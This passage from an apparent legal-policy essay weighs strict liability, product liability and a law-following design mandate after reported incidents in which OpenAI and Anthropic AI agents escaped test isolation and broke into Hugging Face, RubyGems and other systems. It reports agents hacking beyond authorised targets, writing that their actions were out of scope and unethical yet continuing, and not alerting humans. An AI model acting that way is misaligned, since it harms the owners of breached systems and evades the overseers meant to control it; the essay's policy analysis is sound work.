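The victim would need to know whose agents had broken in. Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI told it, and two of Anthropic's three victims had not noticed the intrusions. In May an attack hit RubyGems, a software package registry. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers linked it to OpenAI's agents partly because some package names contained "oai". OpenAI says it is investigating. Strict liability gives companies even less reason to volunteer such information, so strict liability would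 have to come with a duty to notify victims as well as to keep logs.

A developer that expected to pay for every break-in would isolate its tests better or run fewer of them. Running fewer could hurt the public, which benefits from learning how well a new model can hack before criminals use it. But a developer would pay damages only when its agents got out and did harm, so it would owe nothing for a well-isolated test.

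#### Product liability

Hawley told a Senate hearing on 30 September that AI agents are products, and that people who make a faulty product have to pay for the harm it causes. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that he compared the Hugging Face attack to failures that lead to recalls in other industries. The comparison fits the supplier's case much better, because the developer there had licensed an agent to a business. According to OpenAI, the main driver of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model. Product law would probably not cover a model that nobody had supplied to customers.

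Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced a product liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let a plaintiff use circumstantial evidence of a defect when the harm is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. To prove a design defect, the plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. This might be difficult for Hugging Face. OpenAI could surely have isolated its test better, but the poor isolation was a fault in how it ran the model, not in the model's design. To prove a defect in the model, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI could have trained it to be equally good at hacking while reliably hacking only authorised targets.

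Even if a court accepted the claim, product liability would do little to prevent such attacks. It gives a developer a reason to make a model safe by the time it goes on sale, but these intrusions happened during development.

#### A law-following design mandate

A mandate to build agents that refuse illegal means is the only one of the five schemes that would affect the agents' behaviour during the attack. Some agents wrote that their actions were out of scope and unethical but continued anyway, so they evidently understood the rule already. According to METR's account, as quoted in the complaint, the agents also did not try to notify humans. A law-following agent would have refused to join, and one that reported the plan to OpenAI might have stopped the other 700.

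A mandate that applied only at release would have come too late. It would also have to cover internal models, as would the sample rule from O'Keefe and colleagues, which prohibits knowingly possessing an agent that is not law-following. Taken literally, that rule would make development impossible, because every model goes through a stage before it has been taught to follow the law. Soham Mehta, a researcher on the panel that Keith reports, says the whole incident happened during a training run. A workable rule would have to allow unfinished models and require the developer to isolate them, so part of the design mandate would again become a duty on the company.

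The mandate would also have to permit hacking tests. An agent may lawfully attack a computer whose owner has agreed to it, so it would need to tell the systems in the test from all others. OpenAI's agents seem to have known the difference. This was harder for Anthropic's models because the company had told them they had no internet access. An agent that believes this could mistake a real company's server for part of the test and break into it while trying to obey the law, and Anthropic would be at fault.
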